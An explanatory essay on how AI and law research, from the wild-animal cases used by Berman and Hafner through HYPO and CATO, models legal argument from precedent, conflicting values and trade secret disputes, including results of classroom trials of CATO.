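# How AI and law models precedent and conflicting values, and what this offers machines that judge value-laden arguments

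## Precedent, conflicting values and three disputes over wild animals

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law build programs and formal models of legal reasoning. Their work on argument goes back to the 1970s, when Thorne McCarty designed TAXMAN to reconstruct judges' reasoning in American tax cases. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, which compared a dispute with decided cases to find arguments for both sides. In *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues rate HYPO as perhaps the most influential project in the field.

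HYPO left its user to choose the winner. Later researchers wanted a model that could also explain the choice, and some looked to the purposes that legal decisions serve. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor's *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003) takes this approach, treating past decisions as evidence of which purposes the judges put first.

### Following a precedent

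Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries treat an earlier decision, called a precedent, as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way. The undecided case is called the current case. A higher court's ruling normally binds the courts below it. A ruling from another country or state is usually only persuasive, meaning a judge may follow it but need not.

Precedent can hold judges to results they might not have chosen. In the Court of Appeal's *Borwick Development Solutions Ltd v Clear Water Fisheries Ltd* (2020), an English company had lost nine fishing lakes when its lender's receivers sold the land. The company claimed that it still owned the fish, which it valued at more than £1.1 million. English law has always classed fish as wild animals, which nobody can own outright while they live. The company's lawyer objected that these fish had never lived in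 the wild and could not leave their lakes. The court refused to reopen the classification and held that any change was a matter for legislation. It had before it a 1925 decision in which two judges refused to reclassify cats as wild animals to help a man whose pigeons a cat had killed. Whatever they made of the argument, those judges thought the law had been settled for too long for them to change it.

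Even so, the classification did not decide the case. No reported decision settled what happens to a landowner's rights in fish when the land changes hands, so the court had to work out an answer from older remarks by judges and writers, and the company lost. In most of the interesting disputes, precedents are likewise relevant but do not quite cover the case.

### A fox, some ducks and a shoal of pilchards

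In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner gave the field its standard example of such a dispute. Their conference paper argued that programs reasoning from cases needed to represent the purposes of the law. *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, by Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, includes the paper in its selection. The example consists of three old hunting cases. In each, the plaintiff (the party who sues) was pursuing wild animals, the defendant (the party sued) interfered, and the court had to decide whether the plaintiff had a legal remedy.

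The fox came before the Supreme Court of Judicature's *Pierson v Post*, a New York decision of 1805. Lodowick Post was hunting with hounds across a Long Island beach when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued, and a local jury gave him 75 cents. Pierson had the judgment overturned. Justice Daniel Tompkins wrote for the majority that pursuit alone gives a hunter no right to a wild animal. The hunter must capture it, or wound it mortally and keep up the chase, or trap it so that it cannot escape. (Pierson's name comes first because he took the case to the higher court. He was the defendant in the original suit, and the AI literature calls him that.)

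*Keeble v Hickeringill* is a century older. The Ames Foundation's *Establishing the Distinction Between Meus and Tuus*, a chapter of a property law casebook, prints the opinion that Chief Justice Holt gave in the English Court of King's Bench in 1707. Keeble kept a decoy pond, where he used tame ducks to lure wild ones, which he caught and sold. Hickeringill, standing on his own land, fired guns to frighten the birds away. A jury awarded Keeble £20. Holt upheld the award because Hickeringill had harmed Keeble's trade, and it did not matter who owned the ducks. Holt added that if Hickeringill had merely set up a rival decoy and drawn the ducks to it, Keeble would have had no claim. He compared this to a schoolmaster, who may open a better school and take another's pupils but may not lie in wait with a gun and scare them off.

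The English Court of Queen's Bench decided *Young v Hichens* (spelled "Hitchens" by Bench-Capon and Sartor) on 21 November 1844. The plaintiff was fishing in the sea and had drawn his net around a large number of pilchards, except for a gap of about seven fathoms (13 metres), when the defendant rowed up to the gap. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe both men as commercial fishermen and say the defendant spread his own net in the gap and caught the fish. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, he disturbed the fish and they escaped. The defendant won because the plaintiff could take possession only by closing the net. The discrepancy does not affect that reasoning, but it matters if the result is explained by the defendant's own livelihood, because a man who only scattered another's fish would be much like Hickeringill, who used guns to scare away another man's ducks.

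Bench-Capon and Sartor describe the three cases by four features:

| | *Pierson* (1805) | *Keeble* (1707) | *Young* (1844) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff possessed the animals | no | no | no |
| Plaintiff was earning a living | no | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | no | yes | no |
| Defendant was earning a living | no | no | yes |
| Winner | defendant | plaintiff | defendant |

The modellers then treat *Young* as undecided. It becomes the current case, and *Pierson* and *Keeble* become the case base, the set of precedents available for arguing about it. This is an illustration and not a test, because the modellers already knew the outcome. It also pools a New York decision with an English one, as though the same court owed both equal respect.

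### Why rules and facts do not yield a decision

In 1949 the American judge Jerome Frank attacked a simple view of judging, which he wrote as R × F = D, meaning that rules applied to facts give the decision. Bench-Capon and Sartor criticize every part of the equation, and the animal cases support their criticisms.

The table records Keeble as not possessing the ducks. In the version of Holt's opinion that scholars now prefer, Holt likewise says that Keeble could not be expected to know how many birds he had lost, because he had never possessed them. Tompkins took the opposite view in 1805, relying on an earlier report in which Holt described the ducks as being in Keeble's pond "and so in his possession". According to the Ames Foundation, the better version, which probably came from Holt's own manuscript, was not printed until 1815. The New York court and the modern researchers therefore disagree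 about whether Keeble possessed the ducks because they relied on different reports of the same opinion.

The rules are no easier to identify. *Keeble* might stand for the wide rule that anyone who disrupts another person's livelihood must pay. It might equally stand for the narrower rule that anyone who disrupts a livelihood a person is pursuing on his own land must pay. Both fit the outcome, but only the wide rule helps the fisherman in *Young*, because he was at sea.

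A lawyer who presses the narrow reading is distinguishing *Keeble*, which means arguing that the precedent does not govern the current case because the two differ in a way that matters. Tompkins did this in rejecting Post's claim. If Keeble had possessed his ducks, his victory did not help Post, who had never possessed the fox. Any two cases differ somehow, and some differences, such as the colour of Post's horse, are irrelevant, so the argument depends on showing that the chosen difference matters.

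A court cannot distinguish a precedent when every relevant difference favors the side that won it. Suppose a hunter has only sighted a fox when a stranger shoots it. Post had sighted his fox and was chasing it with hounds, and he still lost. The new hunter's claim is weaker than Post's in one respect and stronger in none, so a court that accepts *Pierson* must rule against him. Lawyers say that the precedent applies a fortiori ("with stronger reason"), because the current case is at least as strong for the winning side as a case that side has already won. Post's defeat does not settle the case of a hunter who has mortally wounded the animal, because that hunter has a better claim than Post had. In 1914 a Wisconsin court found for such a hunter, whose wolf another man had finished off and taken.

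That leaves the application of the rules. The rule "If the plaintiff never possessed the animal, the defendant wins" fits *Pierson* well, but its condition also holds in *Keeble*, where the plaintiff won. Bench-Capon and Sartor treat the rule as defeasible, meaning that it gives a reason for an outcome but can lose to a stronger rule on the other side. Declaring it false would leave *Pierson* unexplained. In *Keeble*, the plaintiff's lack of possession counted against him, but the protection of his trade counted for more. An earlier version of the idea comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 used the law courts to argue that the rules people reason with almost always admit exceptions. Treating rules as defeasible creates the problem that most of the later models address, which is how to determine which of two conflicting rules gives way.

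### Values

Berman and Hafner proposed asking what purpose each rule serves. In this literature, a value is a social purpose that a decision serves. Values conflict when each possible outcome serves a different purpose, so the judge cannot promote one without giving up some of the other.

The two opinions in *Pierson* show such a conflict. Tompkins wanted a definite rule "for the sake of certainty, and preserving peace and order in society", and feared that rights founded on mere pursuit would become "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Justice Brockholst Livingston, dissenting, argued from the interests of farmers. Foxes kill poultry, so he thought the law should encourage people to hunt them. He argued that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the prize at dusk, and he would have given the fox to the pursuer who had a reasonable prospect of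 catching it. Neither judge misread the facts, which Pierson had admitted for the purposes of the appeal, and better logic would not have brought them to agree.

Agreeing on the values would not have ended the argument either. In *Allocation*, another casebook chapter, Sheff asks students whether Livingston was right that a ruling for Pierson would discourage fox hunters, and whether Tompkins was right that a ruling for Post would multiply lawsuits. Both questions are about how people behave, and neither judge offered evidence. The formal models mostly leave out such questions, because their builders assume from the start which outcome promotes which value.

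### Three levels of disagreement

Bench-Capon and Sartor sort legal disagreement into three levels, and a party who cannot win at one level has to move up to the next. *Young*, still treated as undecided, illustrates this.

At the lowest level, the parties disagree about which features of the case matter. The plaintiff points out that he was fishing for his living. The defendant replies that he was too, and that the plaintiff had not yet taken possession of the fish. The AI literature calls a feature a factor if it always favours the same side. Even choosing the features takes interpretation. For instance, none of the four features in the table records malice, although Holt stressed the difference between competing with a man's trade and maliciously wrecking it. If malice were included, *Keeble* would look less like *Young*.

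If the parties agree on the features, each side has some in its favour, but the list does not rank them. The argument then moves up to precedents, which record how earlier courts weighed such features against each other. The plaintiff cites *Keeble*, where a man earning his living won although he had no possession. The defendant cites *Pierson*, where the plaintiff lost because he had no possession. Neither precedent covers the case, because Keeble was on his own land and Post was not earning a living. HYPO and similar programs work at this level. They can list the differences, but they give no grounds for deciding whether a difference is important.

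To supply those grounds, the parties must appeal to values that explain why a feature should count. On Bench-Capon and Sartor's account, possession matters because a clear test for ownership reduces litigation. A plaintiff's livelihood matters because society gains from productive work, and his land matters because people should be able to enjoy their property. *Young* differs from *Keeble* on these values, because the defendant in *Young* was also working, so productive work supports both sides, and clarity in the law favours the defendant.

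Bench-Capon and Sartor hold that parties who still disagree about which values come first have left legal argument for politics and general morality. In their view, a community has common priorities among its values, and part of a judge's job is to articulate them. This assumes a lot, since Tompkins and Livingston sat on the same state court, read the same authorities, and put different purposes first. It seems safer to say that a legal system arrives at common priorities over many decisions, as later courts adopt one ranking and drop another, than that any judge finds them ready-made. American courts have by and large followed Tompkins.

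A machine that has to judge value-laden arguments is in the same position as these two judges. Suppose a program must decide whether a firm has made a better case for reading its employees' messages than the employees have made against it. The firm appeals to security and the employees to privacy. If both sides have their facts right and reason validly, checking facts and logic won't decide between them. The program also needs a ranking of security against privacy in circumstances like these. Its designers can write one in, the program can apply one it has absorbed but nobody has stated, or it can infer one from decisions that people already accept. The models of precedent are attempts at the third approach.

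### Trade secrets

Three hunting cases are enough to explain an idea, but to build a working system researchers needed a branch of law with many decided cases and recurring patterns of fact. Most chose American trade secrets law. A trade secret is information, such as a recipe, a manufacturing process or a list of customers, that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue a person who gets the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who uses it in breach of a duty of confidence. A competitor who discovers the same thing independently, or who buys the product and takes it apart to see how it works, has done nothing wrong. In a typical suit, an employee has left for a rival firm and the old employer claims that the employee took its know-how along. The court considers facts that HYPO also recorded, such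 as how strict the plaintiff's security measures were, whether the defendant had signed a non-disclosure agreement and whether the plaintiff had told outsiders. A single case often contains facts that favour each side, as when a firm made its staff sign agreements but then showed the process to visitors. The purposes of the law can also conflict, since a ruling that rewards the firm for its research may stop a former employee from practising a trade.

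## How HYPO compares cases and argues for both sides

HYPO helps a lawyer research a trade secrets dispute. The lawyer enters the facts, and the program returns the best precedents for each side, an outline of how the two sides could argue about them, and further facts that would help one side or the other. The fullest account is Ashley's doctoral dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), which Rissland supervised. The case base held 33 cases, two of them invented, and the program compared them along 13 dimensions.

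### From facts to dimensions

A dimension is an aspect of a case that varies by degrees, from most favourable to one party to most favourable to the other. One of Ashley's dimensions is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed its secret. It ranges from zero to ten million, and each additional outsider weakens the plaintiff's claim.

Every dimension has conditions that a case must meet before the comparison makes sense. The dimension for security measures applies only if two companies make competing products, the plaintiff has information about how it developed its product, and the user has entered what the plaintiff did to protect that information. The dimension also specifies which fact places the case on the scale and which direction helps the plaintiff.

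The 13 dimensions are a mixed lot. The number of outsiders is a plain quantity. For security, the program uses a list of eight precautions, from "minimal measures" to confidentiality agreements with employees. It ranks one firm above another if the first took every precaution the second took and at least one more. If each firm took a precaution that the other neglected, the dimension does not rank them. Some dimensions have only two points: the secret is either technical, which helps the plaintiff, or about a customer's business operations, which helps the defendant. A few have, in effect, one point. A defendant who paid the plaintiff's employee to change jobs has a weaker case for it, but a defendant who paid nobody gains nothing, because the dimension drops out. (CATO, HYPO's successor, replaced dimensions with factors, which are simply present or absent.)

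Ashley found most of the dimensions in the footnotes of legal treatises, where authors group cases that depend on the same kind of fact. He included a dimension only if at least one court had decided a case because of that feature or in spite of it. A lawyer who says a feature matters can therefore always cite a court that treated it as relevant. Ashley decided in advance which side each dimension favors. Nine represent strengths of the plaintiff's case and four represent weaknesses.

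### Which precedent is more on point

HYPO retrieves every precedent that shares a dimension with the current case and arranges them in a claims lattice, a branching diagram with the current case at its root. Along each branch, precedents closer to the root are more on point.

In HYPO, one precedent is more on point than another if it shares with the current case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. If D(c), D(p) and D(q) are the sets of dimensions that apply to the current case c and to precedents p and q, then p is more on point than q exactly when D(q) ∩ D(c) is a proper subset of D(p) ∩ D(c).

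HYPO compares precedents by which dimensions they share with the current case, rather than by how many. Ashley's example is *Structural Dynamics*, a dispute over engineering software. It shares three dimensions with *Amoco*, which the defendant won, and two with *Analogic*, which the plaintiff won. In both *Structural Dynamics* and *Analogic*, there was a confidentiality agreement and a departing employee took development materials. *Amoco* also involved a confidentiality agreement, but no departing employee took such materials. Because *Amoco* does not share everything that *Analogic* shares with *Structural Dynamics*, HYPO treats the two precedents as equally on point. Preferring *Amoco* because it shares more dimensions would assume that every dimension weighs the same, and no precedent supports that assumption.

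### A dispute over rivets

Ashley follows one case, *USM Corp. v Marson Fastener Corp.*, through the whole program. The highest court of Massachusetts decided it in 1979. USM had spent five years developing a machine that made rivets. Marson hired a USM employee to build a similar machine and supplied USM blueprints for the job. USM had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements and had kept the public out of its production areas, but it had not stamped the drawings confidential and had let distributors, including Marson, tour the plant under escort. The court ruled for USM, holding that the owner of a trade secret need not take "heroic measures" to protect it.

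When Ashley ran the dispute as an undecided case, two dimensions applied. USM had taken security measures, and Marson had saved development time, needing 36 months against USM's 60. Twelve other cases in the case base shared at least one of these dimensions:

| Dimensions shared with *USM* | Plaintiff won | Defendant won |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures and defendant's savings | *Space Aero* | none |
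| Security measures only | *Eastern Marble*, *Peggy Lawton Kitchens*, *Plant Industries* | *Healy*, *Amoco* |
| Defendant's savings only | *Analogic*, *Schulenburg*, *Kewanee*, *Telex*, *Widget King* (invented) | *Pressure Science* |

*Space Aero*, a 1965 Maryland decision, has every similarity to USM's case that any of the other cases has, and more, so USM's best opening is to cite it.

HYPO sets out its arguments in three parts: a point for one side, a response for the other, and a rebuttal. Researchers have since had language models write arguments in the same form. USM's point is that it should win because, like the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, it protected its information, and because its competitor saved time or expense by getting hold of it. Marson responds by distinguishing the precedent. In *Space Aero*, the defendant paid the plaintiff's former employee to switch jobs, and the employee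 brought development information along. HYPO finds neither fact in *USM*. Marson has no counterexample, which would be a precedent at least as on point that the defendant won. All three of the defendants' victories in the table share less with *USM* than *Space Aero* does. HYPO offers no rebuttal.

The exchange is fuller when USM opens with a weaker argument. Suppose it cites *Eastern Marble*, another case in which the plaintiff had taken precautions. Marson replies that the defendant in *Eastern Marble* had signed a confidentiality agreement with the plaintiff, whereas Marson had not. It also cites *Healy* as a counterexample, because the plaintiff there took some precautions and still lost. USM then distinguishes *Healy* on the ground that the plaintiff took only minimal measures, whereas USM controlled access to its premises, restricted visitors and bound its employees to secrecy. USM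 adds that Marson saved more time or expense than the defendant in *Healy*.

Marson could not sensibly open with *Healy* itself, because the two cases share only the plaintiff's precautions, which are no reason for a defendant to win. HYPO cites a precedent in an opening point only if it shares at least one dimension that favours the side citing it. It saves cases like *Healy* for counterexamples. If Marson's lawyer opened with *Healy* anyway, USM could answer with *Space Aero*, which is more on point and went the other way, a move Ashley calls trumping.

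The real lawyers and judges argued along similar lines. The court relied on *Space Aero* and *Eastern Marble* and distinguished *Healy* by the lack of precautions. HYPO picked nine cases as USM's best, and the court had cited seven of them in USM's favour. The other two were a decision from 1984 and an invented case. This is good evidence that HYPO argues as lawyers do, but the test favoured the program. Ashley made such detailed comparisons for only four disputes, and all four were already in the case base he had assembled. The court also discussed 31 cases that the case base did not contain.

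The result also depends on the facts Ashley entered. The official who heard the evidence found that Marson had acquired the blueprints improperly. None of the 13 dimensions covers that finding, and Ashley's coded version of the facts leaves out the employee whom Marson hired.

### Moving the facts

HYPO takes its name from hypothetical cases, which American judges use to test a lawyer's position. Ashley quotes the Supreme Court argument in *Sony v Universal City Studios*, decided in 1984, over whether the maker of home video recorders was liable for its customers' illegal copying. A justice asked the studios' lawyer to suppose that ten per cent of programmes were free to copy, and the lawyer said that would make no difference. The justice then asked about 50 per cent. The lawyer eventually said that Sony would be liable even if only one programme were under copyright, provided Sony knew that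 people would copy it. The justice then asked about Xerox, which knows that some people make illegal copies on its machines. To be consistent, the lawyer had to say that Xerox was liable too.

Rissland and Ashley (1986), in *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*, list five moves of this kind that HYPO makes along its dimensions. The program can make a case stronger or weaker on a dimension that already applies, or push it to an extreme. It can supply the one missing fact that would make another dimension apply, or add a dimension that favors the opposite side. It can also start from a case that one side clearly won and add the other side's strengths until the result is in doubt.

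*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) works through an example based on *Crown Industries v Kawneer*. Crown made hydraulic power packs for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of copying them. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff lost after disclosing its secret to 100 outsiders. Crown answers that it told only seven, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won after disclosing to 6,000. Kawneer replies that the 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's seven had not.

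The number of outsiders cannot explain these results by itself, because the firm that told 100 people lost and the firm that told 6,000 won. HYPO therefore changes a different dimension and supposes that the seven outsiders Crown told had promised secrecy. *Data General* would then share two dimensions with the current case and *Midland-Ross* only one of those two, so *Data General* would trump *Midland-Ross*. Crown's lawyer therefore has reason to find out whether the seven promised secrecy.

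HYPO can also raise the number of outsiders Crown told. If it were 150 instead of seven, Crown could no longer say that it told fewer people than the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross*, though it could still point to the 6,000 in *Data General*. If it were 10,000, or ten million, Crown would have told more people than any plaintiff who won. Most people would say that a secret shared with ten million people is no longer a secret, even if they all promised to keep it. Ashley concedes that HYPO has no way to reach that conclusion. Its hypotheticals give a range within which the line must fall, but a lawyer or judge still has to decide where.

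HYPO also uses hypotheticals to supply the counterexamples that Marson lacked. Suppose USM had disclosed its information to outsiders and also to Marson during negotiations. *Crown*, which the defendant won, would share both of those dimensions. *Space Aero* would share the disclosure in negotiations as well as the two dimensions it shared already. Although *Space Aero* would share more dimensions, neither set would include the other, so Marson could answer USM's best precedent with one that was equally on point. *Automated Systems*, which the defendant also won, would be another such counterexample if USM had made disclosures in negotiations and its secret had concerned customers' business operations.

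### What HYPO leaves to the lawyer

HYPO reports which side can make the stronger argument, based on the lattice alone. If only one side can open with a precedent that the other cannot trump, that side has the stronger argument. If both can, the program reports that both have a strong argument. For *USM*, it reported that the plaintiff had the stronger argument. Ashley thought that probably no set of criteria could determine who wins, although later researchers turned the program's comparisons into predictions and scored them.

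*Amoco v Lindley* shows that the argument HYPO rates as stronger can lose. An oil company sued a former employee over a computer system that he had developed largely on his own. HYPO rated the company's argument as stronger, partly because an employer had won in *Structural Dynamics*. The program also listed differences between the two cases, including that the confidentiality agreement in *Structural Dynamics* specifically covered the product and the one in *Amoco* did not. HYPO did not rank this difference above the others, but the Oklahoma court treated it as decisive and ruled for the employee.

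HYPO deliberately puts off assigning weights to competing factors for as long as possible, a policy described in *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988). Other case-based programs of the time ranked features in a fixed order and decided by the highest-scoring match. Ashley objected that a feature which usually outweighs another may not do so when further features are present, or when one of the two is present only to a slight degree. Fixed weights would also hide where the closest precedents conflict, which is what a lawyer most needs to see.

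Ashley and Rissland regarded reasoning from cases as adversarial by nature and held that there is seldom one right answer. This led them away from statistics. A statistical model could treat each precedent as a point in a space of 13 dimensions and fit a boundary between the cases plaintiffs won and the cases defendants won. They had far too little data for that, with only 33 cases, most of which involve only a few of the dimensions. They would have rejected the approach even with more data, because they wanted to model how lawyers reason. A lawyer cannot persuade a court by reporting which side of a fitted boundary the client falls on, and must instead give a reason and answer the other side's reasons.

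A comparison of cases has to start somewhere, and Ashley started with facts, described at a level where lawyers need no further authority. Lawyers can appeal to the principles behind the law to decide which differences matter, but Ashley argues that the losing party will dispute the principle. The other side must then defend it by citing cases in which courts applied it, and must show that those cases resemble the current one in the ways that matter. The principle was supposed to determine which ways matter, so the argument is circular.

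The reply shows that a principle needs cases to support it, but not that cases are enough without principles. When Marson distinguishes *Space Aero* on the ground that Marson paid no employee to switch jobs, USM's obvious answer is that Marson obtained the blueprints improperly, so both defendants cheated, though in different ways. HYPO cannot make that argument because it has no general category of dishonest means that covers both bribing an employee and misappropriating a blueprint.

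## How CATO decides which differences matter

CATO, the successor to HYPO, has such a category. It treats bribery, deception and similar conduct as different ways of showing that a defendant used questionable means, so USM could argue that both defendants belong in that category. Vincent Aleven developed CATO, short for Case Argument Tutorial, in the 1990s as a doctoral student of Ashley, who had moved to the University of Pittsburgh. Aleven and Ashley wanted to teach law students to argue from precedents, and above all to distinguish them.

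### Factors in place of dimensions

CATO covers the same law as HYPO, with 148 cases instead of 33. It replaces HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors, 13 favoring each side, and each factor is either present in a case or absent.

Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* matches CATO's factors to HYPO's dimensions. HYPO's eight-point scale of security precautions becomes two factors, one for the defendant if the plaintiff took almost no precautions and one for the plaintiff otherwise. The number of outsiders who learned the secret becomes one factor for the defendant if there were any, and another if the secret was disclosed in a public forum. Twelve factors have no counterpart in HYPO, and most of these concern how the defendant got the information or could have got it, including by deception, invasive techniques, or taking the product apart.

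A human analyst reads each case and decides which factors are present. The program works only with the list of those factors. This simplification is reasonable for teaching students to compare cases, because two lists are easy to compare.

### Which differences can distinguish a precedent

*Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) gives an example from CATO's lessons. Tony Mason, a tavern owner, invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and took some care to keep the recipe secret. He disclosed it while negotiating with a sales agent of the Jack Daniel's distillery, who knew it was a "secret formula". The distillery then marketed the same cocktail without paying him. Mason's lawyer cites *Boeing v Sierracin*, a 1987 case that the plaintiff won, and the student has to respond on the distillery's behalf.

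| | Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| In both cases | security measures; defendant knew the information was confidential | disclosure in negotiations |
| Only in *Lynchburg Lemonade* | unique product; defendant's product identical | product could be reverse-engineered |
| Only in *Boeing* | nondisclosure agreement; outsiders bound to secrecy; defendant used restricted materials | disclosure to outsiders |

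The cases differ in seven factors, but only four of the differences help the distillery. Three of those four are strengths that the plaintiff in *Boeing* had and Mason lacks. The fourth is a weakness in Mason's claim that Boeing's did not have, which is that anyone could have worked out the recipe by analysing the drink. The remaining three differences make Mason's claim stronger than Boeing's.

Let Pro(x) be the set of factors in case x that favour the plaintiff, and Con(x) the set that favour the defendant. Suppose the plaintiff in the current case c cites a precedent p that an earlier plaintiff won. The defendant can distinguish p by any factor that is in Pro(p) but not in Pro(c), or in Con(c) but not in Con(p). If no such factor exists, the precedent applies a fortiori.

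Students often miss this. They notice that Mason had the only tavern serving the drink, while Boeing's product was not unique, and they argue that the judge should therefore rule for the distillery. CATO responds as Mason's lawyer would, arguing that if Boeing won without a unique product, Mason should win even more easily.

### Abstract factors

The comparison gives the distillery four usable distinctions but doesn't show which ones are serious. Students who used an early version of CATO worked out for themselves whether a distinction was serious. Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, describe two students preparing the defence in a case called *Motorola*. They wanted to cite *Eaton*, which the defendant had won, but Eaton's product could be reverse-engineered and nothing showed that Motorola's could. The students replied that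 competitors already knew the information in both cases. If competitors already know the information, it hardly matters that people could also learn it by taking the product apart.

That early version had no information about why a factor matters, so it could not have produced the students' reply. Aleven and Ashley later added a hierarchy of abstract factors, which are more general considerations that ordinary factors support or undermine. Aleven (2003), in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning*, calls this "middle-level" knowledge, more general than the facts of a dispute but more specific than the broad purposes of trade secrets law.

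The ordinary factors are at the bottom of the hierarchy and five legal issues are at the top, including whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and whether the defendant used improper means to get it. A link upwards means that the lower factor is a reason for or against the one above it, not that it is a kind of it. For example, deception is a reason to find that the defendant used questionable means, and reverse-engineering the product is a reason to find that they did not. Links can be strong or weak.

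A lawyer can downplay a difference if another factor in the current case supports the same abstract factor. Suppose the distillery points out that the defendant in *Boeing* had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement helps show a confidential relationship, but so does a defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, and the sales agent knew that. Mason's lawyer can say that both defendants knew they were being trusted with a secret, even though only one had signed an agreement. A lawyer can also downplay a weakness by citing a factor that cancels it. For example, a plaintiff who told outsiders the secret can reply that the outsiders had promised to keep it.

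If nothing in the current case can substitute for the missing factor, the other side can emphasise the difference. The defendant in *Boeing* used restricted materials, which helps to show improper means, and none of Mason's factors does. The distillery's lawyer can argue that the court in *Boeing* punished underhand conduct and that Mason has not shown any. Mason can partly answer this. In Bench-Capon's list of the issues that each factor bears on, the use of restricted materials also helps to show that a defendant used the plaintiff's information, and the distillery's identical cocktail shows that too. So the difference is serious on the issue of improper means but minor on whether the distillery used Mason's information. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997), CATO chooses how abstractly to describe a difference based on the cases it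 is comparing, and it blocks any reading that other factors strongly contradict.

Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, list eight argument moves that CATO can generate:

- drawing an analogy to a favourable precedent
- distinguishing an unfavourable precedent
- downplaying a distinction
- emphasising a distinction
- citing a favourable precedent to stress a strength
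- citing a favourable precedent to show that a weakness is not fatal
- answering a precedent with a counterexample that is more on point
- answering a precedent with a counterexample that is equally on point

HYPO already had versions of several of these. Downplaying and emphasising are new, because both depend on the hierarchy.

### A doctor, a hospital and a contract

A medical example from Bench-Capon and Sartor shows how long such an exchange can go on. A doctor treating a hospital patient, with whom she had no contract, failed to give a therapy, and the patient's health suffered. In the only precedent, a court held a doctor liable for a similar omission, but that doctor had a contract with the patient. In both cases the harm helps the patient's side. The doctor's side is helped by the fact that she merely failed to act, since the law is reluctant to punish people for doing nothing.

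The patient first explains the precedent simply, by arguing that harm to health outweighs the excuse that the doctor only failed to act. By that reasoning, the doctor is liable here too.

The doctor distinguishes the precedent. She argues that harm outweighed the excuse there only because there was also a contract, and that she had no contract.

The patient downplays the difference by arguing that the contract mattered because it implied a promise of careful treatment, and that a doctor who practises in a hospital makes the same promise. On this view, both cases involve harm after a promise of care. "Promise of care" is the abstract factor, which either the contract or the hospital can support.

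The doctor now restores the distinction by pointing out that the contract also meant the earlier patient was giving something in return, which lawyers call consideration. She argues that liability for an omission requires harm, a promise and payment, and that only the earlier case had all three. The patient might reply that the doctor was going to be paid for her hospital work anyway, and the doctor could then look for yet another consequence of the contract.

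All of these accounts fit the precedent. It establishes that harm and a contract together outweighed an omission, but not what about the contract mattered. A judge's written opinion would often explain that, but a list of factors leaves the explanation out. The argument also depends on who draws the links, and in CATO the designers drew them in advance. A doctor who denied that hospital work implies any promise would be disputing the hierarchy, and none of the eight moves does that.

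In Bench-Capon and Sartor's analysis, emphasising a difference means pointing out that the opponent cannot downplay it. To keep relying on the precedent, the opponent would need an arbitrary preference, which ranks one rule over another without support from any precedent. Unlike the other steps, emphasising offers no new account of the precedent.

### CATO in the classroom

The *Motorola* students were among 17 first-semester students at Pittsburgh's law school who took part in the early trial. Seven used CATO in small sessions, where Ashley tutored them and Aleven typed in their searches. The other ten took classes from legal methods instructors and looked for cases on Westlaw, a commercial database of court opinions. Both groups had two two-hour sessions on the same two problems and completed a take-home test before and after.

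| Average score for making arguments (% of maximum) | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Students taught with CATO | 52 | 41 |
| Students taught in class | 56 | 46 |
| CATO's own answers | 68 | 78 |

The students' scores fell because the second test was harder or its graders were stricter, so the drop doesn't show whether they learned anything. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The graders gave CATO's answers higher marks than any student's, without knowing that a program had written them. Aleven and Ashley acknowledge that CATO's answers may just have been better organised, or easier to read because they were printed. Still, this version of CATO had no hierarchy, so comparing lists of factors was apparently enough to outscore beginners.

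The main evaluation was a later three-week trial in the second-semester legal writing course. Aleven and Ashley compared students who used CATO with students taught in small groups by an experienced instructor. Both groups improved in basic skills by about the same amount, and the CATO group's improvement was statistically significant. The CATO students were less well prepared to write a legal memo, which is a longer and more complicated task. Graders again marked the program's own work without knowing its source, and it scored among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo.

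In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven attributes the students' weaker memos to CATO's teaching method, which had them practise one skill at a time on worked examples. He concludes that lessons should include the full complexity from the start. He may be right, but the teaching method does not explain why the program itself wrote a poor memo. A more likely reason is that good memos take knowledge and judgement that the model does not contain.

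In the summer of 2000, Desai and Ashley tested CATO-Dial, a version of CATO that put the lessons on distinguishing into a simulated courtroom. Students argued against an opposing lawyer, a judge ruled on their points, and an assistant whispered hints. The study began with 45 students who were about to enter law school. They all had the same first six sessions, then one group used CATO-Dial for the last two while the other used ordinary CATO. On five of the six questions in the final test, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. On the sixth, which asked students to apply their skills to copyright law, the CATO-Dial group averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the other group averaged 2. This large difference is weak evidence because only 22 students supplied final results, 15 from the CATO-Dial group and seven from the other, and the losses were uneven.

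### What the analyst decides

These trials all started from the factors an analyst had listed for each case, but lawyers often disagree about which factors apply. CATO's list for *Motorola* included bribery of the plaintiff's employees. The only basis for this in the case summary was that the employees had received "substantial salaries and bonuses" when they changed jobs. The students preparing the defence argued that this was ordinary pay for skilled workers. If they were right, the plaintiff would lose one of its strengths and one of its grounds for distinguishing *Eaton*. CATO could not make this argument because, unlike the students, it did not have the summary. It had only the list, which already classed the payments as bribery and counted them in the plaintiff's favour.

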